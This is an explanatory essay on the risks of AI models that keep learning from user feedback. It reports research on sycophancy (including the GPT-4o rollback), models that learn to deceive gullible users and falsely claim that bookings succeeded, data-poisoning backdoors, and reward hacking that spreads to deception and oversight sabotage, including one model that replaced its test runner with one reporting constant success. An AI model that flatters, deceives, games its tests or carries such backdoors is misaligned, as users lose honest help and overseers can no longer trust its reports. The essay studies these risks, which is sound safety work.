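*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when models would learn such a shortcut in training. In the simplest test, a model repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. Whenever it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is certain to be 0 in the next round. That guess slightly increases the model's error in the current round but makes the next round easier. Models did not learn the shortcut through ordinary training, which adjusted the weights using only the current error. They often did learn it through population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and periodically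 replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that has made its own later rounds easier therefore tends to survive.

That result matters for an update loop because developers also select among versions. A company might train each version only on immediate reactions, run several of them for a month and keep the one with the best figures. If one version had made its users easier to please, the company could select it for that effect without meaning to.

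Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service, where population-based training made readers' interests drift sooner and further. But they had built the drift into the simulation, so we can't learn from the experiment whether real readers' interests would drift.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also used simulated people in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compared how people's tastes changed under different recommenders with how they would change if the system chose items at random. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed people's tastes towards a single point. One that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree, and scored better on a measure of unwanted change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

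*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a later field experiment in which a short-video platform tried to get users to sleep by promoting videos of celebrities urging them to rest between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the people who received the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

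Luo and colleagues think the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity content to find out that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the updated recommender kept serving similar videos. On this account, the campaign changed what people watched without changing their tastes. The explanation fits the data on what people were shown, but the researchers had to infer it because tastes can't be observed directly. A chatbot that learns from user feedback could go wrong in much the same way. If people respond warmly to a reminder to take a break, training may produce more of whatever they responded to, and they may stay longer.

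People can also change their behaviour to steer the recommender, a possibility that *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) examines. Someone might skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it, so their clicks may change even though their preferences haven't.

The best evidence of a change in attitudes comes from X, formerly Twitter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect, and made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities. Switching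 the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why the earlier Meta experiment, which also switched the algorithm off, found no effect.

Neither direction of the switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports another set of experiments, which manipulated recommendations on a YouTube-like site for nearly 9,000 people and found little effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so these experiments are weak evidence about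 years of use.

Recommenders can therefore change some attitudes, and the changes can outlast the algorithm that caused them. None of these field experiments shows that repeated retraining makes people more predictable. Showing that would require tracking both the model's successive versions and the people who used them. The incentive is well established in theory, but it is unproven that industrial recommenders have responded to it at scale.

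### GPT-4o's four days of flattery

Pleasing people is much easier than reshaping their tastes, and there is direct evidence of a deployed language model trying to please its users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

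OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. To prepare an update, the company first trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of saved memories and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

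An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look good separately can do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training stops favouring honesty over flattery when w, the share given to approval, reaches one third. Two separate changes that each added 20 percentage points to that share would leave honesty ahead if only one were adopted. Adopting both would raise the share to 40%, and training would then favour flattery.

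Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because it gave more weight to the test results and A/B data than to the testers' unease.

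The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

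The A/B test was a poor check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that counts the ratings will show an improvement. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy directly and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

If GPT-4o had been learning after deployment, it would have gone through about ten five-hour training cycles between the end of the rollout and Sunday evening, and feedback on each flattering version would have trained the next. The flattery might also have increased too gradually for anyone to notice over a single weekend.

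### Lying to the users who would believe it

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a similar loop could produce worse behaviour than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, over repeated rounds. In each round, other language models simulated users who talked to the current version and rated it. The best-rated and worst-rated conversations became positive and negative examples for training the next version.

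The conversations took place in four settings. In one, people told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth they asked about politics. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in total.

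Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been trained for safety and behaved well in most settings. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted approval. The booking assistant said failed bookings had succeeded, since users tended to punish it for admitting the error. In the political conversations, the model came to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

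These results depend on every user rewarding bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the simulated patients gullible and gave the rest better judgement. The model learned to use what it knew about each patient to identify the gullible ones, and encouraged harm almost only among the gullible.

A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose that 2% of patients are gullible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, and the others do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Giving each group the response it prefers earns 1.00. The developer would see average satisfaction rise from 0.96 to 1.00, and a reviewer who read 200 random conversations would find only about four bad ones. An ad-click model personalises its predictions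 for the same reason, but the worst outcome there is usually an unwanted purchase.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by adding standard safety examples, but this had little effect even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

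Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained therapist model's scores matched the original's. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either, because when the researchers let it think in private before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the patient. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a monitor that took it at face value would have missed the harm.

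The main weakness of the study is that no real person took part. The researchers told the model that simulated users how to give feedback, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. They repeated the main result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small and old now. A newer model might resist this kind of training more, or might be better at identifying which users to target. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators were paid and the model had no information about them, so it could learn only tricks that work on people in general. An agent with months of access to someone's files and email could tailor its tricks to that person.

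### Learning from the next message

A user's next message often contains far more information than a thumbs-up, since it may explain exactly what was wrong. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turned such messages into training data without asking anyone to score them.

One of their examples is a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method goes back to the original question, shows the same model the complaint in advance and recalculates how likely each word of its reply would have been. For each token yᵢ in the reply, the training signal is

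Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where x is the conversation up to the reply and o is the user's next message. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely there. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its signal is about +0.3. When the next message is unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing from it. The method thus gives each token its own signal, which helps with the problem of dividing one vague reward among many actions.

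Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations that contained signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for changes. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, in which another model compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 8.2 points, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Training Qwen3-8B on unfiltered conversations still helped, though less, and lowered its score on the hard prompts by 0.6 points. The conversations were with older OpenAI models, not the models being trained, so the data were not on-policy. Training a deployed model on its own conversations might work better.

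The method also adapted quickly to individuals. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. When the user's preference was reversed, the model soon adapted to the new one. Fast adaptation is useful for style, but it would be a problem if a user preferred to hear that a bad investment was sound.

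Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive, misleading or unsafe answers, and that the method can't by itself separate good feedback from bad. Suppose the model gives a correct date and the user insists on a wrong one. If the model tends to give way when challenged, seeing the challenge in advance will make the correct date less likely, and training will store that tendency in the weights. A user who believes the booking assistant's false confirmation will reply with thanks, and nothing in that message would teach the model to be honest.

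Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's follow-up, to guide how the model interprets the feedback. One principle might be to change an answer only if the user gives a reason. That could reduce sycophancy when the model is right and the user is wrong, but it wouldn't reveal an error that neither has detected.

### When do real users expose cheating?

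Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about live feedback. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but they argue that real users with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But reward hacking happens only when the reward differs from what users want, so that condition assumes the problem is already solved.

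The claim about unforgiving users is more substantial, and it can be tested against the booking assistant. Suppose the assistant gets −1 for admitting that a booking failed and +1 when the user believes it succeeded. Let q be the chance that the user discovers a lie in time for the training program to count it, and let k be the penalty for a discovered lie. Honesty earns more only if

(1 − q) − qk < −1, or k > (2 − q)/q

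If users catch 95% of lies in time, a penalty just over 1.1 times the one for admitting failure is enough to keep the model honest, so an angry reaction only slightly worse than the reaction to an honest failure will do. If they catch 10%, the penalty has to be more than 19 times as large as the one for admitting failure, and if they catch 1%, more than 199 times.

Much of Cursor's work is at the favourable end of this range, because a programmer who runs the code finds out within minutes whether it works, and complains if it doesn't. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits was harder to notice, since each question may have looked reasonable by itself. A traveller with a false booking might not find out until they reach the airport three weeks later, long after a five-hour training loop had rewarded the lie. The bookkeeping agent's errors may surface only in an audit, so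 q would be close to zero for most of its mistakes.

Raising the penalty would not help with flattery, because many people who receive it are pleased. Users in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update approved of it, yet within two days of the full release, users' reactions had convinced OpenAI that it was a mistake. Those reactions helped because people at the company interpreted them and overruled the earlier approval figures, which an automatic loop might have gone on maximising.

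Some users respond to a bad model by leaving, which removes their complaints from the data. Krueger and colleagues describe this effect in news, where an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories drives away moderate readers and keeps the ones who like such stories. Suppose an assistant becomes more flattering, and 700 of its 1,000 users approve of 90% of its answers while the other 300 approve of only 40%. The average approval rate is 75%. If half of the dissatisfied group leave, the average rises to about 81%, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone. The next update will then use feedback from a group that is more tolerant of flattery.

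## Could outsiders teach the model the wrong thing?

Users who reward flattery usually mean no harm, but some people would deliberately mislead a model that learns from them. Companies that run abuse filters have long trained models partly on data from such people. Spammers change their messages when a filter blocks them, and each update to the filter gives them something new to test.

### Spammers who vote for spam

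A spammer can disguise a message to get it past the current filter, or try to poison the model by supplying data meant to teach it something its developer doesn't want. According to Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, poisoning is far more dangerous than disguise to the company's own anti-spam model, because spammers have no direct access to the model to test disguised messages on.

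Gmail's filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that such attacks happen, but Bursztein doesn't say how much extra spam got through, so it is weak evidence about how well they work.

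Attackers also use fake feedback against other people. In 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a black-market post discussed how to use Google against a competitor. Bursztein adds that attackers have often given fake likes to innocent people's content, either to hide their own or to get those people penalised. Many companies limit how often one account or internet address can act, which slows attackers but has also created a busy market in accounts and addresses.

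Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous supposed case of poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the worst messages were copies, because Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to, though some were unprompted. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but, according to PCWorld, did not explain how the attack worked. An open textbook from eCampusOntario presents the case as data poisoning, and many people assumed that Tay had learned the phrases it repeated. It may have, but a bot with frozen weights could also have repeated them.

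### Two hundred votes from one user

Controlled experiments provide better evidence. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a language model for everyone. The attacker could write requests and vote on the replies, but could not write the replies or control the training system. They worded requests so that the model would sometimes give a false answer, then voted for that answer and against the correct one.

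They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 supplied by the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. One false claim was that an invented animal existed. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training, and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the requests. Its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning stayed almost the same, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the change.

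Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without any poisoned ratings and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the weights the same way, while the ordinary ones mostly push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. Something similar happens in Google's ad-click formula, where the weight for "trail shoes" changes only when those words are present, so a million other searches have no effect on it. The comparison is loose because a language model uses the same weights for many subjects.

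Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the danger. In open-ended answers, the model mostly reverted to its earlier answers about the animal and the news. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, the false answer appeared only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, another common way to train on preferences. They call the results comparable, but their multiple-choice figure for DPO is 11%, far below the earlier 51%.

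With insecure code, by contrast, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended coding answers after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, attackers could more realistically teach a model bad habits than false beliefs, which is worrying for coding agents. However, the experiment didn't use a commercial system, and a company should be able to notice one account casting 200 similar votes. But if the developer used a method like that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, an attacker could train the model through ordinary replies, even without a vote button.

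### Does a larger model need more poison?

Hillel and colleagues' result about numbers and shares matches that of a much larger experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They added documents to the training text to teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off a trigger.

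The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest, or roughly 5,400.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that most resembles learning after deployment. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the attack worked. But their attacker wrote the model's answers as well as the requests, which a user of a live product normally can't do.

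Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. It adds that attackers have mainly struggled to get their documents into the training data. Both points are weaker for a model that learns after deployment, because any user can contribute data, and an attacker can test each new checkpoint and try again a few hours later, much as spammers do.

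Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (late 2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small models on partly poisoned text and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The poisoned text was meant to make the agents issue a harmful command when a request contained a trigger. When 0.1% of the original text was poisoned and the trigger was something that occurs naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

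That 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the larger agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. So ten times the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish had almost no effect. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents aren't enough to teach a model harmful actions that have to survive further training. The growth with model size is more worrying, although nobody has tested whether it continues in frontier models.

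### When clean data strengthens the poison

Hillel's and Souly's experiments suggest that clean data does little to weaken an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can even strengthen an attack. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, though they may have carried faint statistical traces of the instruction. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

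Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the original lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so either could account for the German. Suppose training puts 90% of the weight on the task and 10% on the name. When Michael later asks for a short story, only the name's 10% applies, and the model answers in English. The added lists show the same task without the German influence, so nearly all the weight has to go on the name.

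A live product would supply this contrast, because most of its users do similar work without the attacker's trigger. A developer who trained a test model on a suspicious batch by itself might see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by training the real model on that batch mixed with everyone else's data. However, in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding unrelated data weakened it.

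### From spam filters to agents

Cheap accounts would help people attack a learning agent as much as they help spammers. If an attack needs 200 ratings and the developer counts at most five from each account, the attacker has to buy 40 accounts. Coordinated reports are another existing tactic that could be used against a learning agent. A few hundred people who complain whenever an agent refuses a certain request would look much like customers with a genuine grievance.

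An attack on an agent would often take longer to discover than one on a spam filter. Spam that gets past a filter lands in people's inboxes, and honest users report it. A backdoor in an agent does nothing until its trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in one request in a million, a test set of 10,000 typical requests has only about a 1% chance of including it.

Simpler models can have backdoors too. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 digits that carried a white patch and a false label of 7. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. The share of other patched digits that the classifier labelled as 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. But a digit classifier has only ten possible answers, and a spam filter produces little more than a score, so suspicious changes are easier to spot. Bursztein recommends running the old and new spam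 filters on the same mail. If the new one suddenly accepts more messages from certain senders, engineers can read those messages. With an agent, harmless changes in wording would hide the suspicious answers, just as they make it harder to interpret tests that replay fixed questions.

The data are also harder to screen. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model can examine the whole dataset before training starts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn in use, warns that an attacker could instead show such an agent harmful examples one at a time, each of which might look innocent. Users could also restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had removed from the original training text. A filter could read lessons that the agent stored as written notes, but nobody can read a change in the weights so directly.

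### One customer's secrets in everyone's model

A model can also learn something true that it should not repeat. Suppose the bookkeeping agent works for two competing shops and learns that a supplier gives the first shop a 30% discount. If that fact enters the shared weights, the agent might mention it when the second shop asks what discount to request. This could happen without an attacker, although an attacker could also try to draw the fact out with leading questions. The developer can delete a saved note about the discount, but to remove the fact from the weights, the developer might have to return to an older checkpoint and repeat the training without the first shop's data.

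Older systems have a milder version of this problem. Bursztein describes membership leakage, in which an attacker builds imitations of a model to work out whether the original was trained on a particular record. Learning that someone's record was in a cancer dataset could reveal a diagnosis. An ad-click model can leak this way, but it outputs only a probability, whereas a language model can write out the private fact in full.

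Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such leaks. Let A be the training process, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For every set S of possible trained models, the process must satisfy

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. This also limits what one person can achieve by poisoning. But for k people the limit is a factor of e^(kε). For an attacker with 100 accounts, that is a factor of about 22,000, which is no real protection.

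Bursztein calls PATE the best-known defence. It splits the data among several models, has them vote and adds random noise to the result. If each person's data reaches only one of 100 models, that person can change only one vote. This suits a filter that chooses between two labels. An agent's reply contains hundreds of tokens, and a vote on each would leak a little more information about the data, so the developer would have to add more noise and accept worse answers.

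### How much do defenders have in their favour?

Gmail's spam filter has stayed useful through years of attacks, which suggests that learning from users can work even when some people try to corrupt it. Google combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so misleading one component is not enough. Developers can also require a new filter to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages correctly before they release it. Spammers also need volume, because one delivered message earns almost nothing, and a campaign big enough to be profitable attracts many honest reports. An attacker who wants an agent to give away one company's files may not need volume, since a single success may be enough.

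Developers of agents would have other advantages. They decide whose feedback counts, and they could rely more on tasks with checkable results, which false votes can't change. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, though the speed varied between experiments. An agent with a backdoor also has to issue the harmful command, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run.

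These measures would probably stop the single voter in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. A patient attacker with hundreds of bought accounts would be much harder to stop, especially if each account did mostly genuine work and cast only a few false votes.

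## Would a lesson learned in one task change behaviour in others?

Even when no attacker has poisoned a model, ordinary training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A bad update to an ad-click model can make its estimates worse and lose the seller money, but it can't make the model lie to customers, because the model only estimates clicks. A general agent uses the same weights for its coding skill, its refusals and its honesty, so an update that makes a bookkeeping agent faster at matching invoices may also affect whether it admits to guessing.

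### Why click models can afford to forget

A network forgets earlier abilities because training reduces the error only on the examples in the current data. Suppose one weight, w, serves two tasks, and the old task's error is (w − 1)² while the new one's is (w − 3)². Training on the new task alone moves w from 1 to 3 and raises the old task's error from 0 to 4. Training on equal amounts of both moves w to 2, where each error is 1. A network with billions of weights can usually reach a better compromise, but only if its training data cover both tasks.

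An ad-click model has one narrow kind of output, so most of what it needs to remember turns up again in the next day's log. When a pattern disappears from the log, such as a burst of interest in a tournament that has ended, the company often wants the model to forget it. But some missing patterns are still useful. A shop might need last December's patterns again after eleven months without them, and Netflix mixes older data into its daily training to prevent this kind of forgetting.

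An agent's live data contain very few examples of some of its most important behaviour. If one session in 10,000 contains a request that the agent should refuse, an update based on 50,000 sessions would include about five such sessions. In the rest, the right response would be to help.

### Refusals lost to school maths

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much a harmless lesson weakens refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. After further training on 5,000 school maths problems, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests. The figure was 46.4% when they used Python exercises instead of maths, and 6.2% when they used film reviews to be labelled as positive or negative. A developer therefore can't assume that an update is safe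 just because its training data are harmless.

The most reliable remedy they tested is a form of replay, which means training on some old examples alongside the new ones. For the maths training, it stores 250 of the safety examples, together with the scores z that the original model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises

E[ error on the new task ] + λ E[ ‖f(x) − z‖² ]

where f(x) is the current model's scores for a stored request x, and λ sets how strongly training holds them to their old values. Unsafe answers after the maths training fell from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the share of maths problems solved dropped only from 24.8% to 22.0%. When a tenth of the new data was harmful, replay kept unsafe answers to 2.3%, against 76.7% without it.

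The model also became too cautious. In the runs with harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% without replay. Users of a live product would complain, and their complaints would push the next update back towards compliance.

Alssum and colleagues also tried a method that keeps the model's internal activity close to that of the original, so it needs no stored examples. The resulting model refused only 3.0% of the harmless requests and did well when 10% of the maths data was harmful, but at 20%, unsafe answers jumped from 2.7% to 55.6%. A developer whose data come from users can't choose what share is harmful, so a method that fails this suddenly would be risky.

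Replay seems to prevent this kind of forgetting with little extra training, but the experiments used small models and a single round of training, whereas an update loop would have many. Replay also protects only the behaviour that the developer thought to store examples of. Replaying a few hundred refusals of dangerous requests might do nothing to keep the bookkeeping agent honest about a guess.

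### From insecure code to bad advice

Training can also add bad behaviour that was never in the data. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, and emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that follows training on narrow bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits the experiment in which Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment. The team trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

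A live product would rarely train on bad examples alone, so the new experiments mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then passed the standard tests, giving misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers added an instruction to format answers to the same questions as Python strings, a version trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

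In another test, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had confined the misalignment to contexts that resembled the poisonous ones, much as clean data strengthened the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. If a few customers rewarded the bookkeeping agent for flattering figures, it might pass a general honesty test and still mislead other customers whose requests resembled theirs.

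Further training on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers under the Python instruction, to 0.41%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million similar requests would still misbehave about 4,000 times.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that developers can predict where such misconduct will appear. Before any harmful training, they compared a model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts with its average activity on the bad training data. The closer a prompt was to the bad data, the more harmful the model's later answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could therefore test an update by starting with the customer requests closest to a suspicious batch. The method would work less well for single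 requests, since Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts. The developer would also need to know which batch is suspicious.

The size of the effect depends on details that have little to do with morality. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. The evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread is strong, but the size of the effect in one dataset is a poor guide to its size in another.

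### Does learning to cheat spread?

Developers can avoid training on insecure code, but reward hacking arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. An early OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that models trained to cheat on coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on several tests, but 0% misalignment on its main test.

Anthropic found much broader effects in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the company gave models information about possible cheats and then trained them on coding tasks from its own production system. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' aims.

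Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models. They got the models to cheat fairly consistently, but the wider misconduct varied a lot. In one test, a trading assistant can expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat did this in 65% of attempts after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random seed. On most other tests, its rate of misconduct was 10% or lower.

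A later replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), gave a clearer result. It trained the larger Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described some ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, and their misconduct on other tests rose as they cheated more. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

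Researchers could prevent the spread by adding one instruction telling the model that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that hadn't. One explanation is that training a model to cheat with permission is less likely to teach it to break rules in general.

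Jose and Stastny then tried to give the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when they argued with it. Yet once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of how training on that behaviour will affect it.

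Another set of documents linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. A model that read these and then learned to cheat on code gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Learning to cheat had no such effect on a model that hadn't read them. So if a model is updated repeatedly, what it learns in March could determine how far a coding lesson in June affects its other behaviour, and testing the June data alone would not reveal this.

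The strongest evidence against broad spread comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks and let the models discover cheats for themselves. GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran its tests with one that always reported success. The models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks but showed essentially no other misconduct, even when the researchers told a model during training that reward hacking was evil and it kept doing it.

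Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks without changing in character. They concede that their training may have been too weak or too similar from task to task. The models' character could change, though, because ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples made both of them broadly misaligned.

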